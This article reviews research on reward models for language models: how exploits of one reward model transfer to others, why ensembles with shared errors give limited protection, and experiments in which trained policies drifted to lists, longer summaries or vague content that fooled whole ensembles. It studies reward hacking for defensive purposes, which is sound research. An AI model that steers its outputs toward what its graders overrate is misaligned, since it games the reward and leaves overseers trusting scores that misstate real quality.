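# Do exploits of one reward model also fool others? Transfer across models, training data and ensembles

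## Reward models, exploits and how transfer is measured

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number that estimates how much a person would like the response. Companies that build language models use reward models because people cannot grade every response a model writes during training. Instead, a team collects tens of thousands of human comparisons ("this answer is better than that one"), trains the reward model on them, and then uses it to grade responses.

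A reward model sometimes gives a high score to a response that a careful reader would call poor. Such a response is an exploit. Training makes exploits more common, because a language model that learns to raise its score eventually drifts towards responses that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation.

A common defence against exploits is to use several reward models, which works to the extent that they make different mistakes. An exploit transfers if it also fools a reward model other than the one it was developed on. The more often exploits transfer, the less an additional model helps. Transfer also lets an attacker develop an exploit on a model they own and then use it on one they cannot inspect.

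### From preference pairs to a score

Engineers start from a pretrained language model, the base model, swap its word-predicting output layer for a small layer that produces one number, and fine-tune the result on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt x, a response y₊ that an annotator preferred and a response y₋ that the annotator rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts the two scores r into a probability that y₊ wins, and training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

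loss = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the preferred response scores one point higher than the rejected one, the model gives the annotator's choice a 73% chance and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the chance is 27% and the loss is 1.31. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the formula and calls this the most common kind of reward model.

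*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that its reward models picked the right response in 60% to 75% of held-out pairs, and that human annotators typically agree with one another at about the same rate. Errors are therefore common and can be found without searching for rare cases.

A prompted judge does the same job without that training. It is a general-purpose language model that receives an instruction, the prompt and one or two responses, and returns a grade or a verdict. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a judge that answers true or false to each item of a rubric, with each satisfied item earning a fixed number of reward points. Generative reward models fall between the trained scorer and the judge. They are language models trained for judging, but they write out an assessment before naming a winner. *RightDiff* (2026) treats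 these as three separate families, while *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts the prompted judge as the most common generative reward model. For transfer, the useful distinction is whether a scorer was trained on a preference dataset, because two scorers can share the quirks of such a dataset.

A written verdict also has to be converted to a number before it can be used for training. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, describe the usual method as taking the probability that the model prefers a response over a reference response. They find that this probability often collapses when the model reasons in text first, so they instead count how many rival responses each response beats. A judge's "score" may therefore be a grade, a probability or a number of wins, depending on the study.

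### How optimisation finds the errors

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged. Reinforcement learning instead trains the language model, called the policy, over thousands of rounds. In each round, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Engineers usually subtract a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from where it began.

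Either method selects for errors along with quality. Suppose a score equals true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 responses will on average score about 2.5 points above the mean, with 1.25 points coming from quality and 1.25 from error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that quality's share of the gain equals its share of the variance. Whether a second reward model also overrates the winner depends on how much of the 1.25-point error it shares with the first.

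In this toy case true quality keeps rising, only more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues found that it can also fall. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised against the small ones. The large model's score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, they fitted this score with R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the small model's size and data. By this formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. The small models' errors must therefore have been more harmful than independent noise.

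Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth. They found that the gain achievable with a preference dataset grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the dataset's size. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would then increase that gain by about 12%.

### Why raw scores cannot be compared

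Adding 7 to every score that a reward model gives to responses to one prompt leaves the training loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) writes this freedom as r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x), where C(x) can be any function of the prompt alone. Two reward models may learn quite different constants for the same prompt, so if one gives a response 4 and another gives it 1, those scores don't show which model rates it more highly. Even a single model's scores for two different prompts have no common zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device".

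The freedom arises because annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the mathematics does not require this. Comparisons across prompts would fix the constants relative to one another, but few datasets contain them, so researchers need another solution.

Most use z-scores: subtract the model's average score on some reference set of responses and divide by the standard deviation. The choice of reference set matters. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, warn that one average per model, taken over all prompts, does not remove the constants that belong to individual prompts. A safe z-score compares a response with other responses to the same prompt. (GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that Wang and colleagues use, does this anyway: it standardises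 rewards within a group of responses to one prompt, so C(x) drops out.)

Eisenstein and colleagues instead constrain the constant during training. They add a small penalty to the loss, proportional to the square of r(x, y₊) + r(x, y₋), which pulls the two scores of each pair towards opposite sides of zero.

### Counting exploits and transfers

Once scores are on a common scale, a response counts as an exploit of a reward model if it scores above that model's average for the prompt but its true quality is below average. True quality may be measured by human raters, a larger reward model or a judge. The source model is the one on which researchers found the exploit, and the target model is the one on which they try it next. The transfer rate is the share of the source's exploits that also succeed on the target.

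Studies differ in what they count as an exploit. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict test in its synthetic experiments, requiring a z-score above 0 on the attacked model and below −1.96 on the yardstick. The paper describes the lower cutoff as the bottom 5% of ordinary responses, though for normally distributed scores it would be the bottom 2.5%. Elsewhere, the paper accepts any pair of responses that the attacked model and the yardstick rank in opposite orders, a test that similar responses can pass by chance.

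A transfer rate is hard to interpret without a base rate. Suppose researchers find 200 exploits of model A, and 60 of them (30%) also fool model B. B also overrates some ordinary weak responses that nobody selected for fooling A. If it overrates 20 out of 200 of these (10%), about 20 of the 60 successes would have occurred anyway, and the other 40 can be attributed to selecting responses that fool A. With these sample sizes, the gap of 20 percentage points has a standard error of about 4, so it is unlikely to be chance. With 20 exploits and 20 ordinary responses, the standard error would be about 12, and the same gap would be weak evidence of transfer.

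The base rate can be much higher than 10%. If B's scores were unrelated to quality, about half of all weak responses would score above B's average, and a 50% transfer rate would be no evidence that A and B share anything. Exploits are also often long or oddly formatted, and if B overrates long text in general, the fair comparison is with weak responses of similar length.

The transfer rate also depends on direction. If 200 weak responses in a pool fool reward model A, 600 fool B and 60 fool both, the transfer rate is 30% (60 of 200) from A to B and 10% (60 of 600) from B to A.

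The smallest difference between A and B is the random seed for fine-tuning, which sets the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. Changing the pretraining seed makes a larger difference. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the same architecture from scratch, with different starting weights and different samples of text, and then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. Researchers can also change the preference data, by splitting one dataset or by using another with other annotators. They can change the base model, or use a prompted judge instead of a trained reward model. Public reward models usually differ in several of these ways at once, so researchers can't tell from a low transfer rate between two of them which difference caused it.

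### Combining several scorers

An ensemble merges the scores of several reward models or judges into one. Eisenstein and colleagues distinguish finetune ensembles, whose members share a pretrained model and differ only in the fine-tuning seed, from pretrain ensembles, whose members differ in the pretraining seed. The table shows how four common merging rules treat two invented exploits, each scored by five members. The scores are z-scores, so 0 is the score of an average response.

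| Rule | One member fooled (3.0, 0.1, −0.1, −0.2, −0.3) | All members fooled (1.6, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Median | −0.10 | 1.50 |
| Minimum | −0.30 | 1.40 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −0.76 | 1.44 |

When only one member overrates a bad response (a private error), the mean still leaves that response above average, so, as Coste and colleagues say, the mean is not a conservative rule. The minimum needs only one member that does not overrate the response, but it also gives low scores to good responses that one member happens to dislike. Subtracting the standard deviation penalises disagreement; Coste and colleagues instead subtract the variance, multiplied by a weight that they tune. When all members make the same error (a shared error), the choice of rule hardly matters.

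The free constants cause trouble here too. If one member's scores for a prompt run from 11 to 13 and another's from 1 to 3, the minimum always comes from the second member, and the first has no effect. The constants don't change how the mean ranks responses to the same prompt, because they shift every response's mean score equally.

### When the yardstick is fooled too

All these counts depend on how quality is judged, and the judge is usually another model. Human raters are expensive, so they judge few samples. In the study by Bukharin and colleagues, four annotators judged 50 samples per attack method. A large "gold" reward model is cheaper and can score many more, but its own blind spots become part of the measure of quality.

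A response that fools the source, the target and the yardstick is not counted as an exploit, because the yardstick gives it a high score and so the response counts as good. The more widely scorers share a flaw, the more likely the yardstick is to share it and the count to miss it. Suppose source A has 300 exploits, 100 of which also fool the yardstick. Researchers see only the other 200, find that 60 of them fool target B, and report a transfer rate of 30%. If 80 of the 100 missed exploits also fool B, the true rate is 140 out of 300, or 47%.

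Bukharin and colleagues attacked the reward model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. Human raters counted 83% of the attacks as successful, the language model DeepSeek-R1 71%, and Llama 405B only 24%. Part of the gap may come from the stricter procedure for the two language models, which had to prefer the same response in both orders of presentation. But on the other two reward models that the team attacked, Llama 405B's counts were close to the human ones. Llama 405B and the Nemotron reward model share Llama ancestry, so the low count is what one would expect if they also shared errors, though a single comparison cannot establish that.

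Eisenstein and colleagues recognized this risk in their own design, because the largest reward model, which they used for evaluation, was trained on the same preference data as the models under test. They added a prompted judge that had not been trained on those data, and it revealed more reward hacking. A judge from another company is not necessarily independent either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that leading judges from different providers share errors about as strongly as judges from a single provider.

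The search for exploits can have the same blind spot. Bukharin and colleagues train their attacker to find responses that one reward model scores high and a second scores low. The attacker gets little reward for a response that fools both, and the team acknowledges that its method may miss exploits on which all reward models agree. Exploits found this way are a biased sample for measuring transfer, since they have already failed on at least one other model.

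A yardstick with random errors has the opposite effect and inflates measured transfer. Suppose it gives low scores to some good responses at random. If A and B both correctly score those responses highly, the responses are counted as exploits of A that transfer to B. Afrin and Shihab prove the equivalent result for continuous scores. If researchers estimate each judge's error by subtracting a noisy yardstick from its scores, the noise enters every estimate and looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Comparing the judges with one another does not help, because their scores alone cannot reveal a shared error.

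To cancel random noise, Afrin and Shihab use two yardsticks with independent errors. They estimate the judges' errors against each yardstick, then correlate the estimates from one with the estimates from the other. The noise doesn't cancel if the yardsticks err together, so they recommend two that work differently, such as an exact answer-checking program and a held-out judge, rather than two closely related language models. Such a pair is hard to find for open-ended writing, where no program can check the answer.

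## Theory: what an ensemble can remove when its members share errors

The previous section's table of combining rules showed two extremes: an exploit that fooled one member of an ensemble and an exploit that fooled all five. Most real errors lie somewhere in between, and how much an ensemble helps depends on where. Afrin and Shihab put this into a formula. After placing the members' scores on a common scale, they write the score that member j gives to response a on prompt x as

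r_j(x, a) = q(x, a) + b_j(x) + e_j(x, a)

Here q is true quality, b_j is the member's constant for the prompt, and e_j is an error that varies between responses. Because b_j is the same for every response to the prompt, only e_j can change which response wins. A tendency to overrate long answers is part of e_j, even if every member shares it, because it raises the scores of some responses more than others.

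The simplest version of the model splits member j's error into a shared part c, identical for all members, and a private part u_j, independent across members. If each member's error has variance s² and any two members' errors have correlation r, then c has variance r·s² and u_j has variance (1 − r)·s².

### Averaging hits a floor

The mean of J scores contains the whole of c, because every member contributes the same c. The private parts partly cancel, and their variance falls by a factor of J. Adding the two gives

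Var(mean error) = r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/J = s²·(1/J + (J − 1)·r/J)

With s = 1, five independent members reduce the variance from 1 to 0.2, but only to 0.6 if their errors correlate at 0.5. The same formula holds when some pairs correlate more than others, provided r is the average correlation over all pairs and the members have equal error variances.

Dividing s² by this variance gives the effective number of judges, J/(1 + (J − 1)·r). Survey statisticians have long used the same correction when they interview clusters of people, such as neighbours, who tend to give similar answers. Five judges with r = 0.5 count as 1.67 independent ones, ten as 1.82 and a hundred as 1.98. As J grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so judges with r = 0.5 can never count as more than 2. Correlations of this size are realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated that a panel of nine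 judges counted as roughly two independent votes.

Finding members whose errors differ therefore helps more than adding members. Five members with r = 0.3 have a mean error variance of 0.44, lower than an ensemble with r = 0.5 can reach at any size. However, the effective number only compares an ensemble with its own average member, so it doesn't measure how accurate that member is. Four independent judges with s = 2 have the same mean error variance as a single judge with s = 1, so a team that replaces one good reward model with several weak but varied ones may gain nothing.

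### What search does with the remaining error

Variance describes the error on a typical response, whereas best-of-n sampling favours responses that the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab therefore bound the overstatement, meaning the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true quality. If v is the variance of the mean error and K is the number of responses drawn, then on average

overstatement ≤ √(2v·log K)

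plus the members' average constant for the prompt. The argument has two steps. The winner's error cannot be larger than the largest error among the K responses. And if the chance that a single error exceeds t is at most exp(−t²/2v), the chance that any of K errors does is at most K times that, which becomes small once t passes √(2v·log K).

Afrin and Shihab also bound the regret, the quality lost by taking the winner instead of the truly best response. This bound is twice as large, 2√(2v·log K), and does not depend on the constants.

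The table gives the bound for K = 64 and s = 1. The last two columns instead give exact averages for a toy case where quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and quality has a standard deviation of 1.

| Ensemble | Variance of mean error | Bound on overstatement | Actual overstatement, normal case | Winner's true quality, normal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.0 | 2.88 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
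| Five judges, r = 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.23 | 1.11 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited judges, r = 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.04 | 0.96 | 1.91 |
| Five independent judges | 0.2 | 1.29 | 0.43 | 2.14 |

The response with the highest true quality among 64 has an average quality of 2.34. Selecting with a single judge therefore loses 0.69 of quality, compared with 0.49 for five correlated judges and 0.20 for five independent ones. Correlated ensembles still help, but they cannot achieve most of the possible improvement.

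The bounds are loose even when every assumption holds. Afrin and Shihab simulated normally distributed errors for 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and K, with 50,000 prompts each. Overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and regret never exceeded 12% of its bound.

The bounds also assume that errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, so extreme errors are rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, selecting ever more strongly for the score raises quality without limit, as long as quality itself has no ceiling. If errors are heavy-tailed enough, the highest scores come almost entirely from extreme errors, and the quality of the selected responses falls back to the average of unselected ones.

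Kwa and colleagues found that the score distributions of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were consistent with light tails. This is reassuring about the tails, but they think real reward models probably violate the independence assumption. The fall in quality in Gao and colleagues' experiments also suggests this.

Errors with moderately heavy tails fall between the two cases. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) derives a limit for best-of-n that grows as (log n)^(1/θ), where a smaller θ means heavier tails. Going from 64 to 4,096 responses multiplies the limit by 1.41 when θ = 2, which is the square-root case, and by 2 when θ = 1.

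Bounds are harder to prove for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n, because the policy changes in response to earlier scores. Afrin and Shihab extend their bounds to responses proposed one after another, provided the errors stay centred on zero and light-tailed regardless of what came before. They acknowledge that repeated training can break this condition by moving the policy into regions where the members are poorly calibrated. Values of r or s measured on ordinary responses may then be far too optimistic for the trained policy's responses.

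### Why agreement inside the ensemble proves little

It would be convenient if an ensemble's own scores showed how much error its members share. The obvious signal is disagreement, the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. If the members have the same constant for a prompt, its expected value is

expected disagreement = s²·(1 − r)·(J − 1)/J

Five members with s = 1 have an expected disagreement of 0.80 if their errors are independent, 0.40 if r = 0.5 and 0.08 if r = 0.9. The variances of their mean errors are 0.20, 0.60 and 0.92, respectively. For members of a given accuracy, the ensemble whose members agree most is therefore the most exposed to exploits. Disagreement depends only on the private errors, which averaging already reduces.

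Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the members' scores can separate true quality from shared error. Their proof uses any function h of the prompt and response that averages zero over the responses to a prompt. Adding h to the true quality of every response and subtracting it from every member's error changes the shared error but leaves every score the same. For example, if five members all give a response 1.5, the response may be good (quality 1.5, no error) or an exploit (quality 0, shared error 1.5), and the scores fit both cases equally well.

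In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four language models from different families answered 198 graduate-level science questions. On six questions, all four models gave the same answer and the grader marked it wrong. Two of these were formatting mismatches. On each of the other four, the models made the same mistaken assumption, and a check based on agreement would have passed the wrong answer.

Extra assumptions can partly replace outside evidence. CARE, a 2026 method for combining judges, estimates quality from their scores alone by assuming that the judges' shared errors have a particular structure. The accuracy of its estimates depends on that assumption, which cannot be confirmed from the scores.

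Disagreement might still be useful for choosing training data, since it could point to ambiguous prompts. In a small pilot, Afrin and Shihab trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on preference pairs from prompts on which judges disagreed, and compared it with the same model trained on randomly chosen prompts. A held-out judge scored the first model 0.023 higher on average, but with three training runs the 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069, so the result is inconclusive.

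### What two outside yardsticks can and cannot fix

Only an outside yardstick can reveal a shared error, but random noise in the yardstick makes that error look larger. Noise with variance τ² adds τ² to the variance of every estimated error and to the covariance of every pair. With five members, s = 1, r = 0.5 and τ² = 0.5, the estimated correlation is 1.0/1.5 = 0.67 instead of 0.5, and the effective number of judges appears to be 1.36 instead of 1.67.

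The two-yardstick correction cancels this noise. If η₁ and η₂ are the noise in the two yardsticks, then

Cov(e_i − η₁, e_j − η₂) = Cov(e_i, e_j)

because every term with noise in it is zero on average. In a simulation with a true mean error variance of 0.625, a single yardstick with τ² = 1 gave 1.63 and the pair gave 0.62.

The correction works if both yardsticks are right on average, their errors are independent of each other, and their errors are independent of the members' errors. The last condition is the most worrying. If a yardstick contains a fraction λ of the shared error c, subtracting the yardstick removes λc from every member's estimated error. If two yardsticks each contain half of c, the corrected estimate includes only a quarter of the shared variance. Shared error in the yardsticks therefore makes an ensemble look better than it is, whereas noise in a yardstick makes it look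 worse.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, asks whether contamination can itself be estimated. The proposed method needs at least two judges and two yardsticks. Let K be the covariance between two judges, P the covariance between the two yardsticks, and M₁ and M₂ the covariances between the judges and each yardstick. If all judges respond equally strongly to quality and to a single shared error, then

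variance of quality = (K·P − M₁·M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂)

and the shared error and each yardstick's contamination follow by subtraction. For example, let quality and shared error both have variance 1, and let the first yardstick contain half the shared error and the second none of it. Then K = 2, P = 1, M₁ = 1.5 and M₂ = 1, and the formula returns 0.5/0.5 = 1, as it should.

Sunkavalli's simulations also show that trusting one yardstick can hide contamination in another. The second yardstick had a true correlation of 0.5 with the judges' shared error. As the trusted yardstick's own correlation with that error rose from 0 to 0.6, the estimate for the second fell from 0.50 to 0.00, so a badly contaminated yardstick appeared uncorrelated with the shared error.

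The method has not yet worked on real data. Sunkavalli built a preliminary test of whether a panel fits the equal-response assumption. Both real panels failed it, one made up of three people who had rated stories and the other of six language models from different providers. For the six models, Sunkavalli constructed three yardsticks with known correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7 with the shared error. When applied despite the failed test, the formula returned 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03. An error that comes from a prompt template used by every judge is worse, because the test cannot detect it.

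### Audits with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab's most careful audit used grade-school mathematics problems from the dataset GSM8K, where a program can check the final answer, so no model has to judge correctness. SmolLM2, a very small language model with 360 million parameters, wrote 32 answers to each of 320 problems. Five public reward models scored the answers. Three were versions of DeBERTa, one was built on Gemma 2B and one on Mistral 7B. The team evaluated all 31 possible ensembles of these five, using 200 problems for tuning and calibration and the other 120 for the final test.

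Ensembles helped a little. Compared with single reward models, the ensemble of all five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and overstated the winner's score by 0.107 less. The second effect is much clearer, as expected from the theory, because averaging reliably reduces score inflation but does less to improve the quality of the chosen response.

The team also compared six ways of using the five models: the plain mean, the best single model, the minimum, a penalty for disagreement, CARE, and a weighted mean that gives less weight to members with large or widely shared errors. None clearly beat the plain mean on quality. The mean picked a correct answer on 12 of the 120 test problems, although 44 had at least one correct answer to pick. The best single model picked a correct answer on 9, CARE on 11, and the other three rules on at most 13.

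These differences are too small to rank the rules. SmolLM2 solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so there were few correct answers for any rule to select, and the test covered one task and one generator. It also sampled few responses per prompt. Coste and colleagues found that taking the minimum score or penalising variance prevented overoptimisation where averaging did not, but they drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt and had deliberately corrupted 25% of the training labels. The choice of rule may well matter only with that much search and label noise.

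An earlier audit by Afrin and Shihab used general prompts and measured errors against a held-out reward model built on Llama. Four reward models from three families had an effective number of about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation a little above 0.5 between their errors. Noise in the Llama model's scores would inflate that correlation, so the true effective number could be higher. Going from one model to four cut overstatement by 33% with one generator and 46% with another, but cut regret by only 10% and 16%. The audit compared only one model with one group of four, so some of the change may be due to which models the group contained.

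The same team tested how much the choice of yardstick matters by scoring responses with two held-out reward models, one from the Llama family and one from the Mistral family. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the estimated regret was 4.0 by one yardstick and 7.3 by the other. Yardsticks that disagree this much provide little evidence of whether an ensemble has picked a good response, so the two-yardstick correction remains untested on open-ended writing, where people most need reward models.

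Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn the search bound into a guarantee for the mathematics task without assuming normal-like tails. They estimated the error variance from 80 pairs of responses, and in all 855 settings the guarantee was no tighter than the range of the scores. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

### From a transfer rate to a whole ensemble

Most transfer experiments measure how often an exploit of one reward model also fools another. An ensemble that takes the minimum of its members' scores fails only if a response fools every member, and the pairwise rate does not determine how often that happens.

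Suppose five reward models score the same 1,000 weak responses, each model overrates 160 of them, and the transfer rate between any two models is 50%. At least two patterns fit these numbers. The exploits could be spread evenly, so that for each of the 31 possible combinations of models, 10 responses fool those models and no others. Or half of each model's exploits could be universal, so that 80 responses fool all five models and each model has another 80 that fool it alone.

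| Weak responses, out of 1,000 | Evenly spread | Half universal |
|---|---|---|
| Fool a given member | 160 | 160 |
| Fool both members of a given pair | 80 | 80 |
| Fool all five members | 10 | 80 |
| Share of one member's exploits that also fool the other four | 6% | 50% |

In the first pattern, each exploit of member A has an independent 50% chance of fooling each of the other four members, so about 6% of A's exploits (0.5⁴) fool all four. In the second, an exploit fools all four only if it is universal, as half of them are. The minimum rule therefore blocks 94% of A's exploits in the first pattern and 50% in the second, even though every pairwise figure, including the correlation between members' errors, is the same in both.

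*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that, for three or more models, pairwise error rates do not determine how often all the models fail together. It also analyses a mixture in which all m models fail together with probability π and otherwise each fail independently with probability α. The rate of joint failure is then π + (1 − π)·α^m. Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change π.

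Chen's measurements suggest that real models have such a common core of failures. On a set of 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models in the study got the same 17 wrong (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. These figures may not carry over to scoring by reward models, because the study measured wrong answers rather than exploits, and the joint failures disappeared on multiple-choice science questions.

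Transfer rates also usually come from exploits that researchers found by attacking one member. Training against an ensemble instead favours exploits that fool every member, because the optimiser gets no reward for a response that fools A alone if the minimum rule blocks it. If a policy draws 64 responses at random from the pool above, the chance that at least one fools all five members is 47% in the evenly spread pattern and more than 99% in the half-universal one. Reinforcement learning searches much harder than 64 random draws, so even the evenly spread pattern offers only temporary protection if the policy can learn to produce the 10 responses that fool every member.

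## Controlled experiments: changing the seed, the preference data or the base model

Researchers train their own reward models, changing one factor at a time, to find out whether the models share exploits because of a common pretrained base or a common preference dataset.

### Five pretrainings of the same model

Eisenstein and colleagues isolated the effect of pretraining by pretraining one architecture five times and fine-tuning each copy five times, as described earlier. They used T5, an older Google language model, in base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion) sizes, and pretrained every copy on C4, a large collection of web text.

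The team did this for three tasks. In TL;DR, a model summarises a Reddit post, and in Helpfulness, it replies to a user as an assistant. The reward models for both tasks learned from human comparisons. In XSum/NLI, a model summarises a news article without contradicting it, and the scorers learned from examples labelled by whether one text follows from another.

The 25 reward models for a given task and size performed almost equally well on held-out data. At XL size on TL;DR, they picked the summary that people preferred in 71.4% of pairs on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points between models. An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown that they make different errors.

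In the best-of-n experiment, a policy wrote up to 64 summaries of each post, one reward model picked the summary it scored highest, and the other reward models then scored that summary. The table shows average scores for the XL models on TL;DR.

| Summaries drawn | Score from the model that picked | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with another pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
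| 1 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| 2 | 1.309 | 1.245 | 1.159 |
| 8 | 2.157 | 2.001 | 1.806 |
| 64 | 2.881 | 2.631 | 2.349 |

The best of 64 summaries beats a single draw by 2.208 points when scored by the reward model that picked it. The gain falls to 1.958 points (89%) on models with the same pretraining seed but a different fine-tuning seed, and to 1.676 points (76%) on models with a different pretraining seed. So about 11% of the original gain is error specific to one fine-tuning run, and another 13% is error that reward models inherit from a shared pretrained model. The remaining 76% shows up on every model. Some of it is real quality, but some may be error that all 25 models share, so 76% is best read as an upper bound on the real share.

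These proportions barely depend on how many summaries the policy writes. With only two, the gain is 90% as large on models with the same pretraining and 76% as large on the others. This is what one would expect if the models' scores were correlated at about 0.89 and 0.76 across the whole range of ordinary summaries. Drawing more summaries increases the error in proportion to the gain, but it doesn't reach a region where the models suddenly disagree much more.

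Larger models did not remove the gap either. With 64 summaries, the share of the gain that carried over to other pretrainings was 80% at base size, 74% at large and 76% at XL. On Helpfulness, 89% of the gain carried over within a pretraining and 81% across pretrainings for the XL models.

Eisenstein and colleagues also counted how often two reward models picked the same summary out of 64. XL models with the same pretraining agreed 43% of the time and models with different pretraining 26%, compared with 1.6% by chance. This is weaker evidence than the scores, because two models may pick different summaries that are nearly equally good.

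Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the team sampled five summaries per post from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on. It fell most when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower for pairs from different pretraining runs. The policy was moving towards responses on which the reward models disagreed, which is when an ensemble should help.

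### How much an ensemble recovers

Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five from these models and evaluated the results with T5-XXL, a larger model trained on the same preference data. The win rate in the table is the share of prompts on which T5-XXL scored the selected response above one from the unoptimised policy. The reward models being compared are all XL, and each ensemble uses the mean of its members' scores.

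| Scorer | TL;DR win rate, best of 64 | Helpfulness win rate, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Finetune ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

On TL;DR, the pretrain ensemble cut the share of losing responses by about a third, from 14.7% to 10.0%, and the finetune ensemble cut it to 12.7%.

The transfer figures predict this pattern closely. If the variance of one TL;DR model's scores is set to 1, 0.76 of it is common to all models, 0.13 comes from the pretraining seed and 0.11 from the fine-tuning seed. Averaging five fine-tunings of one pretrained model shrinks only the fine-tuning part, which reduces the total to 0.91. Averaging across five pretrainings shrinks both seed-dependent parts, which reduces the total to 0.81. The common part of the winner's score is inversely proportional to the square root of the total variance,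 so it grows by 5% for the finetune ensemble and 11% for the pretrain ensemble. The finetune ensemble should therefore bring about 43% of the pretrain ensemble's improvement, and it brought 45% when measured by T5-XXL's scores. For Helpfulness, the same calculation predicts 56%, and the measured figure was 60%.

For best-of-n with a few dozen responses, it works well to treat each reward model's error as partly shared with the others and partly its own, and an ensemble's benefit follows from how its members' scores correlate. The rule for combining scores mattered little. The mean was usually best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse, though conservative rules did slightly better than the mean on TL;DR with the smaller reward models.

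Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute. An ensemble of five separately pretrained large models reached a win rate of 85.0% on TL;DR, about the same as one XL model (85.3%) with a similar total number of parameters. On Helpfulness, the ensemble did slightly better, 79.2% against 77.9%. A developer with a fixed amount of compute could therefore reasonably train one bigger model instead.

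Reward model exploits matter more under reinforcement learning, because the policy can move much further from its starting point. The next table gives T5-XXL's average score on Helpfulness after training against base-size reward models, at three strengths of the KL penalty.

| KL penalty weight | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
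| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the single reward model, the finetune ensemble and the pretrain ensemble are almost equivalent. As the penalty weakens, quality collapses first with the single model and then with the finetune ensemble. Quality also falls with the pretrain ensemble, but only after more optimisation. With large and XL reward models, the pretrain ensembles showed no such fall at any penalty tested.

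The ranking of the methods stayed broadly the same when PaLM-2, prompted as a judge, replaced T5-XXL as the evaluator. Pretrain ensembles were significantly better than finetune ensembles for best-of-64 on TL;DR. For best-of-32 on Helpfulness, the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly, though both beat single models.

### Exploits that fooled the whole ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared the trained policies' outputs with the text in the preference data. They found five shifts that a pretrain ensemble did not prevent, even with large reward models and the mean as the way of combining scores.

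On Helpfulness, policies began to answer in lists. Lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data, but about 50% of answers after reinforcement learning with the ensemble or with three of the five single reward models. On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length with the ensemble, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. On XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter and lost most of their specific content, measured by the share of numbers in the text. A vague summary makes fewer claims that the article could contradict, so it can easily score well on consistency.

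The team did not ask human raters whether these outputs were worse, and some users may well like lists. The argument that these are exploits is based on how far the outputs moved from anything the annotators had judged, and on the obvious drawbacks of some of the changes, such as leaving figures out of a news summary.

T5-XXL, which was trained on the same comparisons, did not detect the problem. With the TL;DR ensemble, the average T5-XXL score rose from 0.86 to 1.85 to 2.04 as the KL penalty fell from 0.1 to 0.03 to 0.01, and the doubled summaries come from the 0.01 setting.

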